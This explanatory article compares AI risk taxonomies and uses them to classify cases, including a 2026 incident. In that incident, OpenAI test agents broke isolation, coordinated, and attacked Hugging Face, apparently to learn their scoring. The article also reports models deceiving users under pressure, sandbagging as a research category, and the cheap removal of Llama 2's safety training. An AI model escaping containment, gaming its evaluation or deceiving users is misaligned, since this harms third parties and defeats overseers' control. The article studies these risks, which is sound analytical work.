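# Risk taxonomies for AI development and deployment

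## What an AI risk taxonomy is and who uses one

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of categories for the ways in which building or using AI can go wrong, with a stated rule for sorting risks into them. Some taxonomies have only three categories, while the largest collections hold more than a thousand risks. Taxonomies spread after late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks for managing the most severe risks from their own models. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, reports that more than a dozen leading developers had published such frameworks by June 2025. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

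Laboratories, deployers and regulators all use AI risk taxonomies. Laboratories build models, deployers put them to use in products or workplaces, and regulators set and enforce rules for both. A company can be both a laboratory and a deployer, as OpenAI is when its staff use its models for practical work. The risks a taxonomy includes matter to all three groups because people mostly look for risks they have a name for.

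### What a taxonomy contains

The first step in building a risk taxonomy is deciding which risks it covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, covers only capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five tests a capability must pass to count: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar filter with four parts. The model must add risk beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. The forum's filter does not require the danger to be measurable, so a danger that nobody yet knows how to test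 for can pass it and fail OpenAI's.

The sorting rule decides which category a risk belongs to once it is in scope. OpenAI changed its rule in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The old version listed misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions as the sources of risk. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the new version lists third-party manipulation, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The change means that risks are sorted by who started the problem, rather than mostly by what went wrong. If a model deleted the wrong folder, a reviewer using the old rule had to decide whether it had bungled the task or was pursuing an aim of its own. The new rule puts both in the same category. Mowshowitz would keep them separate, and suggests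 four categories instead of three.

Each category needs a name and a definition, and because most disputes are about borderline cases, a careful author includes some of those along with examples. OpenAI's framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lists "Research Categories", which could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model underperforming on purpose), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, partly by limiting the use of its tools for political campaigning. The Frontier Model Forum groups nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones in a single domain,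 on which it sees consensus emerging. A reader who compares only the headings of the two lists could miss that OpenAI places nuclear and radiological risks in a research category and tracks only the biological and chemical ones.

Many taxonomies also rate each risk and list mitigations for it. OpenAI's framework has two ratings, High and Critical, and calls for stronger safeguards at the higher one.

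### Hazard, risk source, harm and mitigation

People use the word "risk" to mean several different things, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a pharmacy's website chatbot tells a customer that twice the safe dose of a painkiller is fine.

- The wrong answer is a **hazard**, a condition or event that could lead to harm.
- **Harm** is the damage done to people, institutions or the environment. Here it is the injury to the customer's liver. If the customer reads the packet first and takes the right dose, the hazard has occurred and the harm has not.
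- A **risk source** makes a hazard or a harm more likely without being the harm itself. Perhaps the pharmacy launched the chatbot in a hurry because a rival chain had one, and nobody tried it on questions about dosage.
- A **mitigation** lowers the likelihood or the severity of a harm. Sending every dosage question to a pharmacist lowers the likelihood. Telling customers to ring a poisons helpline after a large dose does nothing about the wrong answer, but it limits the injury.

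What an organization tracks affects how soon it notices a problem. A pharmacy that tracks only injuries won't learn that its chatbot is faulty until a customer falls ill. It would learn sooner if it tracked the chatbot's wrong answers, and it could spot the risk before the chatbot goes live if it looked at the launch schedule.

### What each group uses a taxonomy for

AI laboratories use their risk categories to decide what to test for and how they must respond to the results. The categories come largely from threat modelling, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how a model could help cause it. They can also start from what a model can do and ask how that could cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both.

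Risk categories can affect how a developer handles a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The possibility of a Critical rating was enough for OpenAI to pause the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and to set up monitoring of the model's reasoning across all its agentic uses, including training and testing. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra,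 thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes ratings of Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two categories.

OpenAI wrote these categories, ran the tests and chose the response, although it promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations also test the model. It can also change the categories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

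Deployers rarely choose how a model works, but they have to know what it could do wrong in their own setting and which controls to put around it. Many start from a public collection of risks. Credo AI, a company that helps businesses govern their AI, built a framework linking more than 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. Its head of AI credits the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from other people's taxonomies, as one of the framework's foundations. An executive at the contractor Leidos describes the same database as an anchor for governance work there. Both statements are testimonials on the website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository. They are decent evidence that companies use the repository, but they provide no evidence about whether it has prevented any harm.

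Regulators use categories to specify which risks a company must assess and report. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act both concern developers of general-purpose models. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with both. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and applied the relevant parts to the legal requirements. A laboratory can therefore have one list of risks for its own decisions and a second document that explains to regulators how that list relates to their requirements.

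### The IST taxonomy of December 2023

The risk from a model also depends on how much of it a laboratory decides to release. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank, built a taxonomy around that decision. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) examines how access to foundation models and their components affects the risk to individuals, groups and society. Foundation models are AI models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Brammer thought the usual debate over "open" and "closed" models was too coarse to answer this question. In early 2023, for example, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, but the model leaked online a week after the company began taking requests.

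The work took about six months. IST held closed-door meetings of a working group of developers, researchers and practitioners, surveyed people at leading laboratories, think tanks, governments and universities, interviewed experts, and had its staff do further research. The group then debated the results over many rounds. IST names fifteen contributors, while others chose to remain anonymous, and it notes that members do not necessarily endorse everything in the text. Brammer acknowledges that some conclusions rest on the group's collective judgement where the literature had gaps, but does not report how many people answered the survey. The taxonomy is best read as the considered view of a well-informed group in late 2023.

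It has six categories:

- *Fueling a race to the bottom*: competition pushes laboratories to cut corners on safety.
- *Malicious use*: people use AI to do harm on purpose.
- *Capability overhang*: a model turns out to have abilities that its developers did not foresee.
- *Compliance failure*: developers or users do not keep to the safeguards and rules.
- *Taking the human out of the loop*: a system decides and acts without a person checking.
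- *Reinforcing bias*: a model entrenches existing prejudice and inequality.

Brammer also names four kinds of benefit, including better cyber defence and faster science, but analyses only the risks, rating each category as access grows.

### Malicious use

Malicious use, in Brammer's definition, occurs when someone uses AI to undermine the safety and security of individuals, groups or society. The resulting harm can be digital, physical or political, and the examples cover a lot of ground:

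- fraud and other crime that relies on AI-generated messages, especially against children and the elderly
- disinformation meant to sow discord, particularly around elections
- surveillance and oppression of minorities and dissidents by authoritarian states
- disruption of critical infrastructure, through stronger attacks or through weaknesses introduced into the systems themselves
- conflict between states, where AI helps a hostile government overcome a disadvantage in power or information

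Brammer calls this risk "downstream", because it comes from what users do with a model and not from how the developer designed it.

Whether a case belongs in this category depends on intent. The pharmacy's chatbot is outside it because nobody meant to hurt the customer. An experiment that Brammer cites is also outside it, because Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 to show how cheaply a criminal could do the same. A criminal who repeated the procedure to write better scam messages would be in the category.

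Two of the examples are less clear. Whether a government counts as "adversarial" depends on who is judging, so the same intelligence tool could be malicious use in one country and national defence in another. Brammer also supports the item on fraud with a study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which language models themselves deceive their users under pressure. The study fits better under taking the human out of the loop, where it also appears.

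### Reinforcing bias

The reinforcing bias category covers models that may further entrench existing social biases and economic inequality because of flawed design or biased training data. Brammer adds that this happens inadvertently, which separates it from malicious use. For example, a hiring tool trained on a firm's past decisions might give women lower scores because the firm used to hire few of them. This counts as reinforcing bias if nobody intended it. If a government builds a tool to pick out members of a minority for harassment, that is malicious use, even if the tool is also biased.

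The definition has some gaps. It refers to existing biases, so a model that begins treating a group badly for a new reason has no obvious place in it. It counts economic inequality only when biased data or flawed design causes it, which excludes inequality caused by a fair system that puts many low-paid people out of work.

Brammer treats this risk as "upstream", meaning that it results from the developer's own choices. Outsiders who can examine a model may find and report its biases, but the developer cannot make people who have already downloaded a biased version replace it with a corrected one. Brammer concludes that this risk fluctuates as access increases while the other five grow, although the detailed ratings for a race to the bottom and for capability overhang also dip once before rising further.

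### The seven access levels

An access level is how much of a model outsiders can reach. The main components are the architecture (the code that gives the model its structure), the weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output), the code for training and running it, and the algorithms that adjust the weights during training. Developers can release these in almost any combination. Brammer reduces the possibilities to seven levels:

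- **Level 0, fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can reach any part of the model, and sometimes only some of its staff can. DeepMind's Gopher was an example in 2023.
- **Level 1, paper publication.** The developer publishes a technical paper, which may give away enough about training to help others copy the model.
- **Level 2, query API access.** Outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers and get back only its outputs. An API, or application programming interface, is the connection that carries the requests. The developer can filter them, limit their number and cut people off.
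- **Level 3, modular API access.** The model stays on the developer's servers, but users, often researchers, can also examine some components or learn about its training.
- **Level 4, gated downloadable access.** Approved or registered users can download the model and some of its components, as with Meta's OPT-175B.
- **Level 5, non-gated downloadable access.** Anyone can download the model and some components, and the developer has little idea who they are.
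- **Level 6, fully open access.** Every component is free for anyone to download, as with BigScience's BLOOM, and the developer cannot take the release back.

Brammer concedes that the scale simplifies, since it ignores the timing of a release and any limit on distribution other than gating. It also ignores who the outsiders are. IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists, as related work, a proposal for "differential access", which would favour defenders when granting access to models with strong cyber skills. A hospital's security team might then get a far more capable service than an anonymous customer, though the scale would put both at Level 2.

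Level 0 is also broad. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the time before release into a research stage, when models run in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and an internal deployment stage, when employees use them for real work. A model must pass a safety review between the two. Both stages are Level 0 on IST's scale, because it measures only what outsiders can reach, not what the model itself can reach. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

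## Choosing what the categories sort by

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in a cyberattack that no person had ordered. One reviewer could reasonably file the event under cyberattacks, another under loss of control, and a third under poor security at a laboratory. Each would be using a different sorting rule, and the choice of rule affects who is given responsibility for preventing a repeat.

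IST's taxonomy sorts risks by several different criteria. A race to the bottom is a cause, malicious use depends on someone's intent, capability overhang concerns what developers know about their own model, and reinforcing bias is close to being a harm. This mixture worked for Brammer, who only needed categories in which the risk might change as access to a model grows. A company that wants each new risk to fit exactly one category needs a stricter taxonomy.

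### Proximate cause

A proximate cause is the one closest to the harm. If a dropped match sets fire to a barn after a dry summer, the match is the proximate cause and the weather is a more distant one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the routes to an AI catastrophe into four proximate causes:

- **Malicious use** is the intentional cause. People use AI to do harm on a large scale, for instance by designing a pathogen.
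- **AI race** is the environmental or structural cause. Competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand decisions over to them, even though this is in nobody's interest.
- **Organisational risks** are the accidental cause. The systems and the organisations that build them are complex, so a laboratory might leak a dangerous model by mistake or fail to notice a flaw.
- **Rogue AIs** are the internal cause. The trouble comes from the system itself, which people cannot control because it is more intelligent than they are.

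The main attraction of this rule is that each cause has its own kind of remedy, so knowing a risk's category gives a rough idea of who should address it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models to prevent malicious use, and international coordination to slow a race. For organisational risks, they suggest audits and better information security. Rogue AIs call for more technical research than the other three categories, because they see control as a problem inherent in the technology.

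The weakness of sorting by cause is that one cause can lead to another. In one of the paper's examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, its model leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. Three of the paper's four causes contribute to the harm, but only malicious use is its proximate cause. A race will rarely be a proximate cause, except perhaps in the paper's scenarios of automated warfare, where rival military systems escalate a conflict before anyone can step in. A reviewer who recorded only proximate causes would therefore almost never record racing, while one who recorded every contributing cause would count the leaked model three times. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their four sources trigger and reinforce one another. Their list is better for finding places to intervene than for giving each event a single label.

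### Accountability

Another option is to sort by who is responsible. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, borrow a method from safety engineers, who draw a "fault tree" that starts from a failure and divides it with yes-or-no questions until every possibility has a place. Their tree starts from the condition that AI has harmed a whole society, and asks five questions about the people who created it:

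1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, *wilful indifference*.
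5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponisation*. If they were, it is Type 6, *state weaponisation*.

Every harm falls into exactly one type if each question has a clear answer. Critch and Russell warn that this guarantees very little. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it wouldn't be useful. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

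Type 1 does best by that standard. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though no single company was responsible. Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story in which companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live. By then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down easily. An earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had no category for such a case, because he assumed that the creators of a system share an intention.

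The tree is hard to apply in practice because most of its questions are about what people expected or intended, which outsiders often cannot know. A company also has a reason to claim that it foresaw less than it did, since that moves the harm from "wilful indifference" to "worse than expected".

The other problem is that the questions concern a system's creators, while much of the harm comes from its users. Suppose a gang uses an ordinary chatbot to write thousands of scam messages. The gang intended harm, but the company that made the chatbot did not. Read literally, the tree puts this under Type 3 or Type 4, depending on what the company foresaw, unless the gang's adapted version of the chatbot counts as a new creation. This makes sense for a court deciding whether the company is liable, but it would be an odd way for the police to classify the gang's crime.

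### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both categories focus on the last step before the harm and so leave out the earlier ones.

Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly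 thinking of cutting the self-driving unit, and a better vision system would not have removed that pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings that shape people's decisions. One test for a structural cause is whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a better-guarded model would have been enough, the problem can reasonably be called an accident or misuse. If almost anyone in the same position would have done the same thing, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

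AI can also change the structure itself. Suppose AI made it much easier to track another country's missile submarines. That country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Nobody would have misused AI and no system would have malfunctioned, but AI would still have made the war more likely.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of independent experts, also sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places cyberattacks in the first and loss of control in the second. The third covers effects on society, such as disruption to jobs, rather than the pressures on developers that concerned Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

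The boundaries between accident, misuse and structure are hard to draw, and negligence is the most awkward case. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader understands the author to mean that a catastrophe could come from negligence without anyone intending it, which would fall somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone when the risk comes from deploying a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

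Structure has the opposite problem, since it can cover nearly everything. Most accidents have some bad incentive behind them, and so do many crimes. One could limit the category to risks where structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would then be vague, according to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective that complements the other two, which seems the better use of it. A reviewer can ask about incentives for every risk on the list and keep a separate category for cases like the submarines, which do not fit anywhere else.

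### Legal duty

Regulators can avoid some of these arguments by sorting risks according to what a company has to do about them. Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers "systemic" risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

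The Code has two layers. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers who sign it compile a list of possible systemic risks from broad types, such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
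- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

One advantage of a compulsory list over the other sorting rules is that a developer cannot skip cyber offence just because its model seems harmless. Overlap between categories also matters less. A model that can hack without supervision raises two of the four risks, but at worst the developer examines the same behaviour twice.

The AI Act's own examples of systemic risk include harmful bias, disinformation and models that copy themselves. None of these is among the four listed risks, at least by name, so whether they are included depends more on the developer's judgement. Racing is also missing, understandably, because although a developer can test its own model for hacking skills, it would struggle to assess the competitive pressure on a whole industry and could not remove that pressure alone.

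### The two taxonomies in the MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to bring all these lists together in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Their paper, *The AI Risk Repository*, addresses the use of one term for different risks. A "privacy" risk, for example, can be that a model leaks personal details from its training data or that a government surveils people, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other.

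A search in April 2024, along with follow-up searches and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising records first. They stopped once relevant records no longer turned up. The team then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts and other contributors had recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74. Only 25 of the 74 are peer-reviewed articles.

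Five of the authors copied out the risks in each document, staying close to the original wording. This gave 1,725 entries but fewer distinct risks, because an entry can be a broad category such as "privacy risks" or one of its subcategories, and a risk that appears in ten taxonomies can produce ten entries.

When Slattery and colleagues tried to put all of these into one scheme, they found that some of the original authors had sorted risks by how, when or why they arise, while others had listed specific hazards and harms without exploring the causes. The specific harms often did not fit the causal categories, and the causal categories were too broad to be much use alone. The team therefore decided to build two taxonomies and classify each risk under both.

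They built both in the same way. They took an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the entries with it, changed it wherever entries did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. For the causal taxonomy they started from Yampolskiy's 2016 list of pathways to dangerous AI, which distinguishes dangers that arise before and after deployment, and those with external and internal causes. After three rounds they had three questions:

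- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system make the decision or take the action that caused the risk?
- **Intent:** was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after the AI is deployed?

Each question has a third answer, "other", for risks that are mixed or unclear. The risk of the pharmacy chatbot recommending twice the safe dose would be classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

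The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 list by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which sorted language-model risks into six areas. The entries that most often didn't fit those areas were about the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or poor governance. The final version has 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The chatbot's answer belongs under misinformation.

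Anyone citing a subdomain should give its name as well as its number, because the numbering varies between sources. In the 2026 paper, cyberattacks and weapons are 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the repository's website, reverses these two numbers.

The team could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) by cause. Most of the rest gave too little information or did not describe a risk at all, such as a heading that read "Governance - Regulation" without saying what was risky about the regulation. The classified entries divide as follows:

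| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI system, 42% | Human, 38% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | about 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment, 13% | Post-deployment, 62% | 25% |

The entity row adds up to 101%, probably because of rounding, and another passage in the paper gives the human share as 37%. With either figure, risk taxonomies attribute almost as many risks to human decisions as to AI systems. A company that takes "AI risk" to mean only risks caused by AI systems would miss a large part of these lists.

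The figures reflect what authors have chosen to write about, and long taxonomies influence them more than short ones. They don't measure how often anything goes wrong. The low figure for pre-deployment risks could mean that development is fairly safe or that authors have neglected it. Slattery and colleagues say their review cannot settle what the right balance would be, but they worry that a heavy focus on deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development itself. Laboratories now run capable agents for long periods before release, so this worry looks more pressing than it would have a few years ago.

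The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains in the domain taxonomy, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. A company that adopts one published taxonomy as its checklist will probably miss whole subjects, which it can quickly identify by comparing the list with the 24 subdomains.

The AI Risk Repository acknowledges limits to its causal taxonomy. Many risks come from a person and a system together, and forcing a choice between them hides this. The line between pre-deployment and post-deployment is also less clear than it looks, because developers keep retraining and updating models already in use. The repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would classify risks the same way the team did.

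### Whether racing belongs in a list of harms

IST lists a race to the bottom alongside malicious use and bias. The MIT domain taxonomy similarly puts competitive dynamics in the same domain as inequality and environmental damage. The items in each grouping may not be the same kind of thing.

One way to check whether an event is a risk source is to imagine that it happens and nothing follows from it. If attackers shut down a hospital's computers, the shutdown itself does damage because staff can't open patients' records. If two laboratories rush their models to market and both models turn out to be safe, nobody is harmed. By this test, racing is a risk source and a cyberattack is not. In the Uber crash, the harm was a death, the hazard was a car that did not brake for people, and the risk source was the pressure to look good beside competitors.

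*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) builds this distinction into its taxonomy. Its three main categories are misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended) and systemic risks. It puts race dynamics in a separate group of "risk amplifiers", which make every other risk more likely or more severe. Racing adds to misuse when powerful models reach criminals before there are good defences. It adds to misalignment by leaving less time for safety research and testing, and to systemic risks when companies build AI into critical infrastructure before society has adapted. If racing were a fourth main category, it would be hard to separate from the other three.

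Grey and Segerie's amplifier group is a problem because it also contains accidents, which can be hazards without amplifying anything. In one of their examples, OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign in the training of GPT-2 and ended up with a fluent model that produced the most offensive text it could. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that their categories overlap and say they chose them to help with explanation.

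*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) lists risks and their sources separately. It identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources, drawn from 86 documents selected from an initial 1,781. The list of sources includes "dangerous development races", "winner-take-all dynamics" and "geopolitical competition for superiority", which is consistent with the test above. But arms races appear in the list of risks, under "Security". Regulation is also split between the lists, with oversight that fails because AI changes so quickly listed as a risk and development that outpaces regulation listed as a source. Some untidiness is to be expected, since Uuk and colleagues describe this as a first version based on a rapid review. They also set out to record how academics describe these risks, and academics do not keep causes and harms apart either.

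There are still good reasons to give racing a prominent place. An organisation that lists only harms can overlook what makes them likely, as with the pharmacy's hurried launch. Racing also needs different remedies from most harms, since a single company that slows down may lose its place to a less careful one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky behaviour, coordinating a change in everyone's behaviour is sometimes the only policy that works.

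A second list, linked to the first, answers both concerns. Racing keeps its own name and remedies, and an arrow links it to each harm it makes more likely. With two lists, an organisation also avoids counting the same danger twice when it adds up scores. The MIT repository almost has such a list in its causal taxonomy, but the three questions there cover who acted, whether they meant to and when. They leave out incentives, which may be part of the reason competitive dynamics ended up among the domains.

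### Sorting the Hugging Face intrusion

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the intrusion and published its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation had been exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was probably to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

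**IST.** Taking the human out of the loop fits the attack better than malicious use does, because the agents chose a target and acted without a person's approval. Malicious use includes attacks on infrastructure, but it depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI ordered this one. The agents also ignored the limits of the test, but compliance failure concerns the conduct of developers and users. CyberScoop's *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks* gives the example of users who change an open model where no authority can reach them. To use that category here, a reviewer would have to show that OpenAI had neglected a safeguard or a rule.

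In Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy, the intrusion fits rogue AIs well. That category includes "proxy gaming", in which a system pursues a flawed measure of success to an extreme, and agents that attack a company to learn about their scoring look like a case of it. The intrusion also fits organisational risks, because OpenAI's containment failed. The first label suggests research into how models acquire their goals and the second suggests better security and outside audits, and OpenAI would presumably want both.

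In the MIT causal taxonomy, the classification depends on whose action the reviewer looks at. If the reviewer looks at the agents' action, the entity is AI and the intent is intentional, because the break-in was an expected result of what the agents were trying to do. If the reviewer looks at OpenAI's decision to run the test with weak isolation, the entity is human and the outcome was unintentional. Timing is less ambiguous. The agents were in a test, which suggests pre-deployment, the group with only 13% of the entries, but if they ran on a model that customers were already using, a reviewer could argue for post-deployment.

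Under the EU Code of Practice, the intrusion counts as both loss of control and cyber offence, and there is no need to choose between them because a developer must assess both. It is less certain that the intrusion was systemic in the EU AI Act's sense, since it targeted one company. But it is strong evidence of what such models could do on a larger scale, which is what the assessments are meant to examine.

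Of the four, only the EU's list records that the event was a cyberattack. IST's taxonomy lists attacks under malicious use, a category that does not fit this event. Hendrycks and colleagues and the MIT causal taxonomy sort by cause. A security team using one of these three could easily miss the event when searching its records for cyberattacks. The MIT domain taxonomy would not help much, since it also puts cyberattacks under malicious actors, and a strict reviewer would file the intrusion under AI systems that pursue their own goals. It does have a subdomain for risks from several agents acting together, which none of the other three provides.

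## Defining race dynamics

Suppose two laboratories competing to be first release rival chatbots in the same week. One dropped a month of safety tests to make the date, while the other finished every test it had planned. Competition has so far made only the first laboratory less careful. If the second laboratory skips tests next time because it expects the first to do so again, the two have entered a race to the bottom.

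**Race dynamics** occur when competition to be first or ahead changes how much care developers or states take. A **race to the bottom** is the narrower case in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because others may do the same. Published taxonomies define these terms differently, and some would count both laboratories as racing from the start.

### What the published definitions require

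IST named its category "fueling a race to the bottom". In Brammer's account, laboratories compete to get their models widely adopted, and the market will probably settle on a few leaders, as it did for operating systems and mobile platforms. A laboratory that falls behind now may lose years of future profits, which could tempt it to release early and cut corners on safety, security and ethics. Brammer says the analysis assumes a "winner takes all" market, so the definition requires both competition and a large reward for leading. The definition covers the temptation to cut corners, whether or not a laboratory does so.

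The assumption about the prize also affects the ratings. Brammer rates the risk as low for a fully closed model and for one that outsiders can only query, since rivals learn little from either. Publishing a technical paper raises it to medium because the paper may show competitors where they can save effort. Releasing a model that anyone can download raises it to high, because the best such model becomes the standard that every laboratory has to beat. But being first may be worth less if rivals can download the best model and build on it right away. Brammer keeps the prize fixed as access grows, so the high rating for open models depends on the assumption that the winner takes all.

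MIT's subdomain 6.4, "competitive dynamics", is broader. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave a panel of 272 experts its full wording in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It describes AI developers or state-like actors rushing to build and use AI for economic or strategic gain, which makes them more likely to release unsafe or error-prone systems. The definition doesn't require a particular kind of advantage or a skipped test, because people who hurry make mistakes even when they follow every step. But it leaves out most deployers, such as a pharmacy chain that rushes out a chatbot because a rival has one, since they are neither developers nor state-like actors.

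The panel rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the joint most severe of MIT's 24 risks, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations carry on as they do now. These figures show how seriously experts take racing, but they are forecasts, and the definition is so broad that each expert could have imagined a different route to the harm.

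*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the same definition alongside a related one, "governance failure", which covers rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI. A single launch can involve both, as when a laboratory skips a test to beat a rival (competitive dynamics) and no law requires the test (governance failure).

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their "AI race" into a military race and a corporate one. In the military race, states hand decisions to automated weapons and cyber systems because a human would respond too slowly. Often, states are competing only to avoid defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who think that more autonomous weapons carry a 10% chance of losing control of a superhuman AI, while holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their country might accept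 the 10% risk, even though losing control of the AI could kill everyone on both sides.

In the corporate race, companies compete to release the first product rather than the safest one. The category also includes companies replacing workers with AI to keep up with competitors. This may harm the workers but need not reduce safety, so the corporate race is broader than a race to the bottom on safety.

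*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the strictest definition. In its "unsafe development race", two teams compete in the hope of wealth or power, and each is motivated to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. The standard is society's view of acceptable risk, not the team's own past behaviour, so a company that had never tested its models would qualify even though it hadn't reduced its testing.

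| Definition | Who competes | Prize | What happens to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brammer: race to the bottom | Laboratories | Winner takes all | Laboratories have a reason to cut corners |
| MIT: competitive dynamics | Developers or states | Any strategic or economic advantage | Unsafe releases become more likely |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: military race | States | Avoiding defeat | States automate decisions despite the danger |
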